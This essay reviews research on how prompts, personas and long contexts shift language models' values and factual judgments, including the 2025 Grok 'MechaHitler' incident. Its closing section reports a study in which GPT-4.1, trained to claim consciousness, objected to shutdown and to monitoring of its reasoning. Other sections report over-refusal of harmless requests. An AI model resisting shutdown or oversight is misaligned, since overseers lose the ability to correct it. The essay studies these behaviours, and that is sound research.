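More recent models apply a prompted outlook when they judge individual cases. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. They gave these to four models and asked who was to blame in 131 real disputes between people who knew each other, such as partners or relatives. They chose disputes that had divided human judges, so there was no agreed answer to score the verdicts against. On factual tasks, which do have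 correct answers, personas can lower accuracy.

Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the storyteller least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed them most. Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberal ones gave more to care and fairness. Social class did not significantly affect the amount of blame. Some of these verdicts could result from reasoning, since a person who values loyalty has grounds to judge a disloyal brother harshly. But the personas had more effect on the amount of blame than on which party received more of it. In three of the four models, including GPT-4o, every group of personas on average blamed the storyteller more than the other party, as did the model with no persona.

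### Roles and worldviews

Many real system prompts give a role and never mention a value. To find out what a role implies, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six companies four one-line identities:

- "You are an AI agent."
- "You are a philosopher."
- "You are a tax accountant."
- "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes."

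They also used a 171-word contemplative prompt that set out four principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. Emptiness means that things have no fixed essence, and non-duality means that the division between self and world isn't fundamental. Both ideas are best known from Buddhism.

The models took two surveys under each prompt. The first used 18 statements, such as "I tend to see the world as pretty safe", to score how good, safe, enticing and alive (full of purpose and intention) a respondent thinks the world is. The second had 42 questions with 119 possible positions on human nature, morality, society and reality. One question is whether human interests should come first in decisions about land and resources, or whether the interests of all living things should count alongside them.

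The identities barely changed the general beliefs. "AI agent" and "philosopher" had no effect on any of the four scores, and the two accountant identities had small effects. The identities had more effect on answers to the worldview survey. The philosopher identity shifted answers towards the view that reality has a spiritual dimension, and the accountant identity shifted them towards hierarchical authority. Both accountant identities shifted answers towards putting human interests first in decisions about nature. The tax evader identity changed the most positions, especially on moral and social questions.

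Being an accountant doesn't imply believing that people matter more than forests. The models may have been imitating a conventional professional, or following an association between accountants and money. By contrast, neither job suggests much about whether a person sees the world as beautiful or dangerous. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that general beliefs are more stable dispositions, while answers to the worldview survey depend more on the role a model is playing.

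The survey formats may also contribute. The first survey lets a model move one step along a six-point scale, but many questions on the second force a choice between two or three positions. A model that leans only slightly towards one position could switch to another even if the prompt has only a small effect on it.

The contemplative prompt changed more than half the positions. Models became more likely to say that truth is relative, that nature is conscious and that all behaviour is determined. They became less likely to say that people have an innate tendency towards evil or that achievement gives life its purpose. The prompt also raised the safe and alive scores by about 0.6 standard deviations, bringing them closer to the human average.

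The prompt helps explain this difference from the identities because it states a view of reality, so some of the changes were close to restating the premise. A model that has just read that separate selves are an illusion doesn't need to infer much to answer a question about consciousness in nature. The prompt was also many times longer than any of the identities, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues didn't try a neutral prompt of the same length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stating a worldview from the effect of giving the model more to read.

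Without any system prompt, the models described the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than people do. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 70B to find the cause. The version with only pretraining gave answers like people's on three of the four scores, and its enticing score was slightly too low to match theirs. The version with post-training scored lower on the other three: good, safe and alive. Perhaps a model that learns to look for harm in every request comes to describe the world as harmful. If so, a value (avoid harm) produced a bleak factual outlook that nobody intended. But two versions of one model aren't enough to show which part of the training was responsible.

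### Effects on safety

The prompts also affected how models handled dangerous requests. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested the models on 300 harmful requests about scientific subjects, such as how to spread a disease at a public event. With no system prompt, three models almost always replied safely, and the other five did so between 36% and 72% of the time. The philosopher and AI agent prompts barely changed the rate of safe replies. The accountant prompt raised it moderately, and the tax evader and contemplative prompts raised it sharply.

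Simple imitation doesn't explain the result for the tax evader, since imitating a criminal should make a model more willing to help with crimes. The tax evader prompt also made models refuse many more questions in a test of 250 that sound alarming but are harmless, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (which means stopping a computer program). Mentioning a crime therefore seems to have made the models refuse more in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't play the part at all, and said in every recorded reply to the survey of general beliefs that it was not such an accountant.

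The contemplative prompt raised refusals of harmless questions only slightly, which makes it a more promising way to improve safety, though it's unclear whether the change in worldview made the models safer. Models that moved further towards moral relativism also tended to become safer, with a correlation of 0.66. But Lopez-Sola and colleagues picked out this correlation as the largest of 39, and models that moved further towards relativism also tended to refuse more harmless questions.

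### Changes during long conversations

Models can change their stated worldview even when nobody gives them one. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages on any topic, then gave them the surveys with the conversation still in view. All four scores for general beliefs rose. More worldview positions changed than with the setup prompt alone, so the prompt can't account for the whole effect. The models moved towards moral relativism and belief in a conscious nature, as they had under the contemplative prompt.

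Of the 30 conversations, 21 drifted into what Anthropic has called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state in which the copies exchange gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual language. Of the other nine, one between copies of Grok 4.3 became stuck on the legal proceedings over a flood. After the conversations, every model that had room to improve gave more safe replies to harmful requests. The increase was larger after the blissful conversations, but this comparison is unreliable because those conversations came mostly from different models than the rest. DeepSeek V4 Flash also became safer after a conversation about arithmetic, so spiritual content can't be the whole explanation. Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests after the conversations as before.

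The effect of a value stated in a prompt can fade over a long conversation. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a test in which only the first of 100 turns included an instruction to express strong benevolence or the reverse. The researchers then measured the benevolence in each later answer. Under both instructions, the answers gradually drifted towards neutral. The effect of the instruction against benevolence faded slightly faster, perhaps because it went against what the model had learned in training.

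The decline can be much quicker. In one set of ten-turn conversations in *Model vs. User* (2026), one model's score for expressing a value fell from 2.10 to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. Llama-70B fell steadily from 1.13 to 0.40, while the smaller Llama-8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Ranking these models by their first replies alone would have given the wrong order for most of the conversation.

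Where an instruction appears also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that a persona is especially robust when it is in the system prompt. If the software resumes a session with the earlier conversation but without the system prompt, whether the model keeps the persona depends on what happens next. Developers have reported that several programs that run AI agents mistakenly drop the system prompt in this way.

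Even a system prompt that stays in place can lose influence. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. They suggested that a fixed-length system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that sycophancy, a trained tendency to please the user, may make the drift worse.

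Findings differ on which conversations cause drift. *The Assistant Axis* measured drift from the internal activity of three models and found it mostly in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations were generally stable. But *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift during long coding sessions in models from ten organisations. It measured drift from the models' replies rather than their internal activity, and its main session had 9,643 steps, far more than an ordinary conversation. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so it doesn't show that their values changed. A reminder exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual assistant manner in all 23 models tested.

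*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' divergence from the intended behaviour levelled off. A prompted value could still fade away if the model settles close to how it behaves without the prompt.

A model can also misrepresent a person's values from the start and show little drift afterwards. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people values from a real survey and had them talk to each other repeatedly. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of the people simulated by GPT-4o drifted, as did 6.4% of those simulated by Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. Yet the values of the simulated society differed systematically from those in the survey. The paper measured drift from each simulated person's first two conversations, so a model that misrepresented someone consistently from the beginning would appear stable.

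### When new material competes with the old value

After a prompt states a value, the text that follows often contains arguments against it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. GPT-5 changed 72.7% when another model used facts to persuade it, and 60.8% when the other model appealed to values.

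The models may have been right to change their minds in some of these cases, since a good argument should sometimes change a person's mind, and the researchers had chosen safety requests on which models disagreed. Changes are more worrying when nobody is trying to persuade the model. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures, and models generally moved towards the political views in the texts they read.

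Geng and colleagues then tested whether particular sentences caused the change. They removed up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each political question. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time, as often as with the full text. They concluded that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. That may be right, but 200 sentences are a small part of a book, and the rest could still contain relevant arguments. Grok 4 also changed its position 90% of the time when it read only the 200 most relevant sentences from these texts, so those sentences were enough to change its answers, though not necessary.

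Geng and colleagues also measured changes in the models' actions, using tasks in which the choice of a tool implied an opinion, much as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. During persuasion, the models' stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while their tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who checked only a model's stated positions could miss some of the change in its actions.

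### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also runs it as an account that replies to posts on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views as long as it could substantiate them.

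On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, and named three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

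None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. xAI said they made Grok put engaging the user above its core values and reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. If so, the extremism came from the posts, and the prompt led Grok to copy it. This doesn't easily explain all of the replies, because Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users. In those cases, Grok may have associated a willingness to offend with the kind of person who often advertises it online. Both explanations could be true, and xAI's experiments are the only direct evidence about the individual lines.

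The published prompts had a less dramatic effect on ordinary political questions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a New York Times test that put 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok with the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If the prompt had simply given Grok a right-wing persona, both groups of answers should have moved to the right.

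The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a version of Grok for businesses, which lacked xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers than the public version to the same questions. The public version's slant therefore probably came from its prompts. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics when given the prompt from May, but with the prompt from 6 July it said the data associated the left with more violent incidents.

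A model that accepted its instructions might reasonably change such answers somewhat. If the media really were biased, the model should be less certain of what they reported, but their bias wouldn't be evidence that the opposite was true. Permission to be politically incorrect gives no information about violence.

Grok 4, which xAI released that month, inferred what opinions to give from even less information. According to xAI's account, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was Grok 4 and xAI had made it. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject so that it could match the company's view. xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt that required Grok's responses to come from its "independent analysis".

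## Do stated values change what a model says is true?

A value given in the prompt can justify changing a model's opinions, since opinions depend partly on values, but it can't justify changing the model's estimate of a fact, such as whether crabs feel pain.

### What caution may change

Suppose a company uses a model to review patches, which are proposed changes to its software. Half of all patches fail. In one patch, the model notices features that are four times as common in working patches as in failing ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by the ratio of these likelihoods:

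odds of failure after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | patch fails) / P(evidence | patch works)

The odds start at 1 to 1 and become 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%.

The company then tells the model that approving a bad patch is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. The company would say this whether or not this patch works, so the statement multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability that the patch is bad stays at 20%. But the threshold for rejecting a patch falls from 50% to 9.1%, so the model should now reject a patch that it would have approved before.

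| Case | Stated chance of failure | Expected cost of approving | Expected cost of rejecting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, equal costs | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | Approve |
| Patch A, bad approval costs 10 | 20% | 2.00 | 0.80 | Reject |
| Patch B, bad approval costs 10 | 6% | 0.60 | 0.94 | Approve |
| Patch B, same costs, inflated estimate | 12% | 1.20 | 0.88 | Reject |

Caution changes the recommendation for patch A but not the estimate. Patch B is safe enough to approve even at the higher cost of a mistake. If the model raises its estimate for patch B from 6% to 12% because mistakes are expensive, it counts the cost twice, once in the probability and once in the threshold, and rejects a patch that the company's policy would accept. The 12% will also mislead anyone who later uses it for another purpose.

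A stated penalty can occasionally be evidence of how likely failure is. A company might impose a heavy penalty because its recent patches kept failing, and a model that inferred this would be right to raise its estimate of the failure rate. A fair test therefore has to include the failure rate, so that the model has nothing more to infer from the penalty.

### Testing probabilities and thresholds together

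Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four AI code reviewers in *When Policies Change Probabilities*. They used 720 patches from 360 software issues, with one patch per issue that passed its tests and one that failed. Every prompt gave the failure rate as 50%. One version of the prompt treated approving a failing patch and rejecting a passing one as equally bad, while the other treated approving a failing patch as ten times as bad and stated the resulting threshold.

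The reported probabilities differed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average when the policy changed. Most of that difference was noise, because the reviewers also gave different answers when they were given the same prompt twice. Beyond this noise, the policy moved the estimates by 2.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3.8 for Grok 4.3, 4.9 for GPT-5.5 and 6.8 for Mistral Medium 3.5. The DeepSeek result is compatible with no effect.

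The direction of the change also differed between reviewers, so the policy didn't simply make them more pessimistic. They approved far too many bad patches under the stricter policy. Rejecting every patch would have lost 1 point per issue, but GPT-5.5 lost 3.74. Rejecting the good patch accounts for at most 1 point of that loss, so GPT-5.5 must have approved at least 27% of the failing patches. Kudum and colleagues also applied the strict threshold to the probabilities GPT-5.5 had given when both kinds of error had equal penalties, and the loss fell to 1.08.

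The reviewers may have decided first and then chosen a number to fit. A reviewer inclined to approve a patch can report a 30% risk when the threshold is 50%, but has to report less than 9.1% under the strict policy. Mistral's answers suggest that the printed threshold influenced it somewhat. When a second model had cleared a patch, Mistral gave the exact threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, but it never gave that number in the matching cases where the prompt didn't include it. Kudum and colleagues can't tell whether Mistral copied the number, used it as a starting point or picked it to justify rejection. They also changed the costs and the threshold together, so the printed number may have mattered more than the value behind it.

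*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* used a similar test on six small open models, with 200 cases from medicine, finance and other fields. The researchers asked for a probability five times without mentioning any payoffs and took the average. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence with payoffs and asked for a probability and a decision. Random variation alone would produce an average difference of

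√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

where σ_C is the usual spread of answers with payoffs and σ_A the spread without them. If both were 5 points, for example, a difference of 4.4 points would mean nothing. The models changed their stated beliefs once payoffs appeared, and also acted against the beliefs they stated. The researchers then fine-tuned them on their own original probabilities, paired with the decisions those probabilities justified. This made them substantially more coherent, including in fields that the training had left out.

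Larger models sometimes keep their estimates steady. In the exam experiment from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated confidence barely changed as the penalties rose. A prompt can still make a model more cautious. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o declined to answer 72% of a set of factual questions when the prompt urged caution and 35% when it didn't. Under both prompts, the models in the study were more likely to decline questions they would have got wrong, so their caution wasn't random.

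A distorted probability does less harm if the model doesn't use it to decide. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested this with medical diagnoses and found that reported probabilities often left out information that affected the models' choices. These failures were small in the strongest models, so their stated probabilities are worth protecting from irrelevant influences. To do this, Kudum and colleagues suggest asking for the probability without mentioning the stakes and letting ordinary code apply the decision threshold.

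### Motivated reasoning in models without a persona

Costs are an unusually clear-cut kind of value. Loyalties and political commitments are better known for distorting people's judgement. Psychologists call weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already favours motivated reasoning, and contrast it with reasoning that aims only at accuracy.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments that had originally involved 8,558 people. They gave ten models the original materials and no persona. In one of the original experiments, people read about a US energy law, and being told beforehand that they would later need to justify their party affiliation made them agree more with their party's position. Another tested whether warnings and corrections restored support when people were told that experts' claims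 about fracking or carbon nanotubes had become politicised. The other two varied how divided the parties seemed over subjects such as oil drilling and taxes.

To compare models with people, Pate and colleagues averaged the answers in each experimental condition and calculated Kendall's tau. This measure takes every pair of conditions and checks whether people and the model put them in the same order:

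τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

This is the simplest form, which ignores ties. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The scores for policy opinions ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three of the 22 that could be calculated were significantly above zero. Even at the highest score, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order.

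For two of the experiments, Pate and colleagues also classified each change from the control condition as an increase, a decrease or not significant, and counted how often the model's result matched the human one. The match rate ranged from 36% to 71% in the energy experiment and from 17% to 54% in the one on drilling and immigration. This measure is less reliable than it looks, because when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even a tiny change can be statistically significant.

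Many models also declined to answer. Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an experiment if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition, which removed 18 of the 40 possible comparisons. Only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B had enough answers in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had enough in none. In the energy experiment, the motivation given in the prompt affected how often some models declined. Claude 3 Haiku declined often only when the prompt encouraged party loyalty, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined often when it gave no motivation. The comparison of opinions leaves out this effect, and the answers that remain may not be typical. When the researchers asked some of the models to explain their reasoning, those models declined much less, but their answers still didn't follow the human pattern.

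A simpler reason to expect this result is that a model without a persona has no party, so asking it to justify its party affiliation gives it no conclusion to favour. The study shows that these prompts don't produce human-like shifts in opinion by themselves. But it provides little evidence about whether a model with a definite commitment would misjudge facts, especially as its main questions were about support for policies.

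### What happens when the model has a persona

Early studies of personas found large effects on factual accuracy. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas and tested them on 24 sets of questions about subjects from mathematics to law. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 was more than 35% less accurate as a "religious person" or a "physically-disabled person" than as a "human". On college chemistry, its accuracy as a religious person fell by 69%. Its accuracy did not drop significantly with personas of men, women or white people. When asked directly, the same model answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

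More than half of the disabled persona's errors (58%) were refusals, in which the model gave the disability as its reason for not answering. The rest were ordinary mistakes with no such explanation, so a user would have had no warning that the persona was responsible. Telling the model not to rely on stereotypes barely helped. The prompts asked the model to act like the persona. One said that its answers should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the model seems to have filled in those abilities from stereotypes. Religious faith doesn't make a person worse at chemistry problems, and motivated reasoning doesn't explain the religious persona's errors well either, because a religious person has no stake in the answer to most of these problems.

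In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave models the instruction "You are a" followed by one of 162 personas. As a control, they tried 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant", which had much smaller effects than the personas. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 39 percentage points lower as a "person with fascism ideology" than as an "asexual person". These were the worst and best of the 162 personas, so the gap exaggerates the effect of a typical one. Across models, accuracy was higher with liberal or democratic personas than with fascist, populist or nationalist ones, and average accuracy on a general knowledge test rose with the persona's level of education.

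Personas reduced overall accuracy much less in a stronger model. Averaged over the three tests, the gap between the best and worst personas was 21 points for GPT-3.5 and under 5 for GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues also found the least bias in GPT-4 Turbo, though 42% of its personas still did significantly worse on at least one set of questions.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on political personas. Pate and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Saloni Dash and others, whose title reports "human-like motivated reasoning" in models with personas. Pate and colleagues also tried personas with realistic combinations of age, party, income and other traits in the experiment on fracking and nanotubes. These changed the answers, but the pattern still didn't match the human one, with every tau below 0.24. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman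 and colleagues, 2026) found that left-wing and right-wing personas polarised models' endorsement of political messages, particularly when the messages used persuasion techniques, but endorsing a message isn't the same as judging it true.

Stated values may distort a model's judgments less when it has access to evidence. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots that checked news headlines using web sources. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. Some of this difference came from the sources, because each chatbot could use only certain websites.

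In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) studied how a persona affects a model internally. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones on uncontroversial subjects, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is science fiction or a romantic comedy. They then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes.

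On ordinary facts, the probes stayed accurate under both personas, except for one whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. On 360 statements about disputed subjects such as COVID-19 and election integrity, the readings shifted with the persona's politics. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe's median probability of truth rose from 86% without a persona to 98% with the liberal one. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% on all three types of probe. But even the conservative persona rarely led the model to deny climate change.

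Personas therefore seem to have a narrower effect than they used to. Stronger models no longer lose much general knowledge when they take on a character, but open models still treat disputed facts differently depending on the character's politics. The evidence for this comes mainly from small or older models, and none of these studies measured how a political persona affects the factual accuracy of the leading models of late 2026.

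### When the user holds the value

A model with no persona of its own can also be sycophantic, changing its answers to suit the user's values. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a widely used test that gives the model a user's profile, such as a conservative's or a liberal's, and then a multiple-choice question. The model counts as sycophantic if it picks the answer that matches the user's views. But most of the questions, which come from surveys of philosophers, language researchers and the American public, are matters of opinion, so a model can fail the test without saying anything false.

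Newer tests come closer to measuring changes in factual claims. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had people rate how closely a model's explanations of subjects such as inflation and climate change reflected their own politics. These ratings measure whether an explanation fits the reader's outlook, not whether it is accurate. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) introduces a test that separates the effect of a user's political biography from that of loaded terms and political assumptions in the question. Separating them matters because a user who mentions "illegal aliens" both reveals something about their politics and changes the wording of the question.

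The most precise measurements concern users who reveal what they believe about a particular fact. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 factual claims, such as whether daily social media use harms teenagers' mental health by more than a certain amount. They generated 32 prompts about each claim, ranging from sceptical to convinced, and removed those that contained new evidence. Other models then estimated how likely the user and the reply each made the claim sound. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line on the log-odds scale:

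logit(probability expressed by the model) = α + β × logit(probability expressed by the user)

The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. A model scores 0 if its answers don't change with the user's view, and 100 if they shift as much as that view does.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
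| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Suppose GLM-5.2 treats a claim as 50% likely when the user seems undecided. Its score implies that its answer will express a probability of about 65% in conversation if the user instead sounds 90% sure, and about 82% if the user gives it a task that takes the claim for granted. For Claude Fable 5, starting from the same 50%, the figures are about 51% and 60%. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered, such as writing a report to support discharging a patient who the doctor says is at no serious risk. The exact scores depend on which of two models wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's, although the ranking of models hardly changed.

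Even a bare opinion can be weak evidence, so it may be reasonable for a model to move somewhat towards the user's view. To account for this, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of each question: one with no opinion, one saying that a named third person expected a certain outcome, and one saying that the user did. A model that treats opinions only as evidence should not follow an unknown user more than an unknown third person.

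Most of the models followed the user more than a third person. Starting from 50%, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 2 points further for the user, and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B moved about 26 points further. GPT-4o mini moved about 8 points for the third person, so most of its movement wasn't specific to the user. Atwell and colleagues also compared each answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. Following the user increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, but could accidentally reduce it when the model had underreacted.

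These experiments leave out the most important case for value premises, in which a user states a value and then asks a factual question. Tests that state a user's politics mostly ask for opinions, and tests that ask about facts mostly state what the user believes about those same facts. If a model changes its answer about whether crabs feel pain, the change is harder to justify when the user has said "I care about animals" than when the user has said "I think crabs feel pain", because only the second statement gives a view on the question.

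### Three explanations and how to separate them

If a model becomes more confident that crabs feel pain when the value in its prompt changes, it might be weighing the evidence with a bias. It might instead be accurately portraying someone whose judgement is biased, in which case the mistake is the character's. Or it might be giving the answer it predicts the user wants to hear.

One way to test the last explanation is to hide the model's answer from the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) did this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took exam questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim by the user that a particular wrong answer was right. In some prompts they told the model that the user would see its reply, and in others that only an independent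 grader would. The false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

The models also followed false claims from other sources, and they followed an expert or a reference work more often than the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's. This looks more like trusting information too readily than like seeking approval. It also means that a model can appear less sycophantic because it resists suggestions in general. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But on a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 also followed a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

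Shapira and colleagues found further support in two small open models. They set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that contributed to agreeing with mistaken users. The models then agreed with users less and accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed.

These results don't rule out an attempt to please as the original cause, since training that rewards agreement could leave a model with a habit of agreeing even when nobody is watching. Both versions of the prompt also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any attempt to please in both. The study found no consistent link between accepting false claims and excessive validation of users' moral views, so its conclusions may not apply to stated values.

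If the model is instead portraying a person, its errors should resemble that person's, and they should disappear when it is asked to step out of the role and give its own estimate. Some evidence fits this explanation, since models showed less knowledge when playing people with less education, and the political personas in Kozlowski and colleagues' study affected answers about disputed claims but not about ordinary facts. Other evidence suggests that the portrayal is often inaccurate. Gupta and colleagues' disabled persona followed a stereotype, and Pate and colleagues' realistic personas didn't respond as people had.

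Biased weighing is the hardest to detect from final answers, but Atwell and colleagues' method could expose it, because it asks for each ingredient of Bayes' rule separately. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that crabs feel pain, and then reads that injured crabs guard their wounds. It says that crabs would do this with a probability of 60% if they feel pain and 30% if they don't. Its estimate should then be

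(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 57%

If a prompt about the importance of animals raises the model's answer to 73%, its other numbers should show why. If the two likelihoods are now 80% and 20%, which do give 73%, the model has changed how it weighs the evidence. If they are still 60% and 30%, the increase came from something other than the evidence.

A model could adjust the likelihoods to please an animal lover, so an experiment would also need to vary who holds the value and who will read the answer. If the likelihoods shift only when the user holds the value and will see the reply, that would suggest the model is guessing what the user wants. If they shift only when the model is speaking as an animal advocate, the better explanation is that it is playing a role. If they still shift when the answer goes to a private grader and the model is asked for its own estimate, that would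 be good evidence of biased weighing. Atwell and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues each used part of this design, but their prompts stated an opinion about the answer, not a value.

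## Why do models trained to claim consciousness acquire new preferences?

A conclusion about what ought to happen needs both a value and a fact that connects the value to the case. In most of the experiments so far, researchers supplied the value. They can also supply a fact and see which values the model brings to it. By Hume's rule, a claim about what a model is, such as "You are conscious," doesn't by itself imply that deleting the model would be wrong. But a model that learns to claim it is conscious may start objecting to deletion anyway.

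Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consciousness Cluster* on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious or having feelings. They fine-tuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which it says it is conscious and has feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the training examples never mention, such as its views on shutdown, keeping memories between conversations, and people monitoring its reasoning. They repeated the experiment with two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. They took no position on whether any model is conscious.

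To test whether any strange self-description would produce the new preferences, the researchers also trained copies of GPT-4.1 to make other claims. One copy learned to say that it runs on a toaster, one to deny being conscious, and one to claim to be a conscious human. In the online discussion of the study, the lead author, Chua, reported that the toaster model behaved much like the original GPT-4.1, so an odd self-description is not enough to produce the effect. The model that claimed to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI, which suggests that the latter wasn't simply imitating a person.

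### What changed and what didn't

The strongest shifts in GPT-4.1 concerned self-preservation. The trained model objected more to shutdown, deletion of its parameters and changes to its persona, and it sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown, which the original never did. It also asked for more autonomy, disliked having its reasoning monitored, and said it deserved moral consideration. Chua and colleagues found no clear change in its attitude to having a physical body or to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The two open models shifted in the same directions, but less.

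Some of the model's actions changed too. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning that AI models write before they reply. The GPT-4.1 trained to claim consciousness sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring and protect the models' privacy. It did so openly, and only because the user had asked for its ideas. Chua and colleagues saw no sabotage, and the models kept helping with tasks that they said conflicted with their preferences. In a separate test for harmful attitudes, the trained model sometimes wished for unlimited autonomy, but only under one of ten prompts, and it said it would use that autonomy to keep helping users. The trained models also expressed more empathy towards people.

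When Chua and colleagues prompted the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as they did with training, but much further. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, already resembled the trained GPT-4.1 on several preferences, and their responses express uncertainty about whether they are conscious. The resemblance is weak evidence about cause, because Anthropic could have trained some of these preferences into its models directly.

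### An old value and a new fact

One commenter on the study argued that the training had hardly changed GPT-4.1's values. On this view, the model already had opinions about how people should treat a conscious AI. It then learned that it was one, and drew the conclusion:

1. It is wrong to delete a conscious AI.
2. I am a conscious AI.
3. So it is wrong to delete me.

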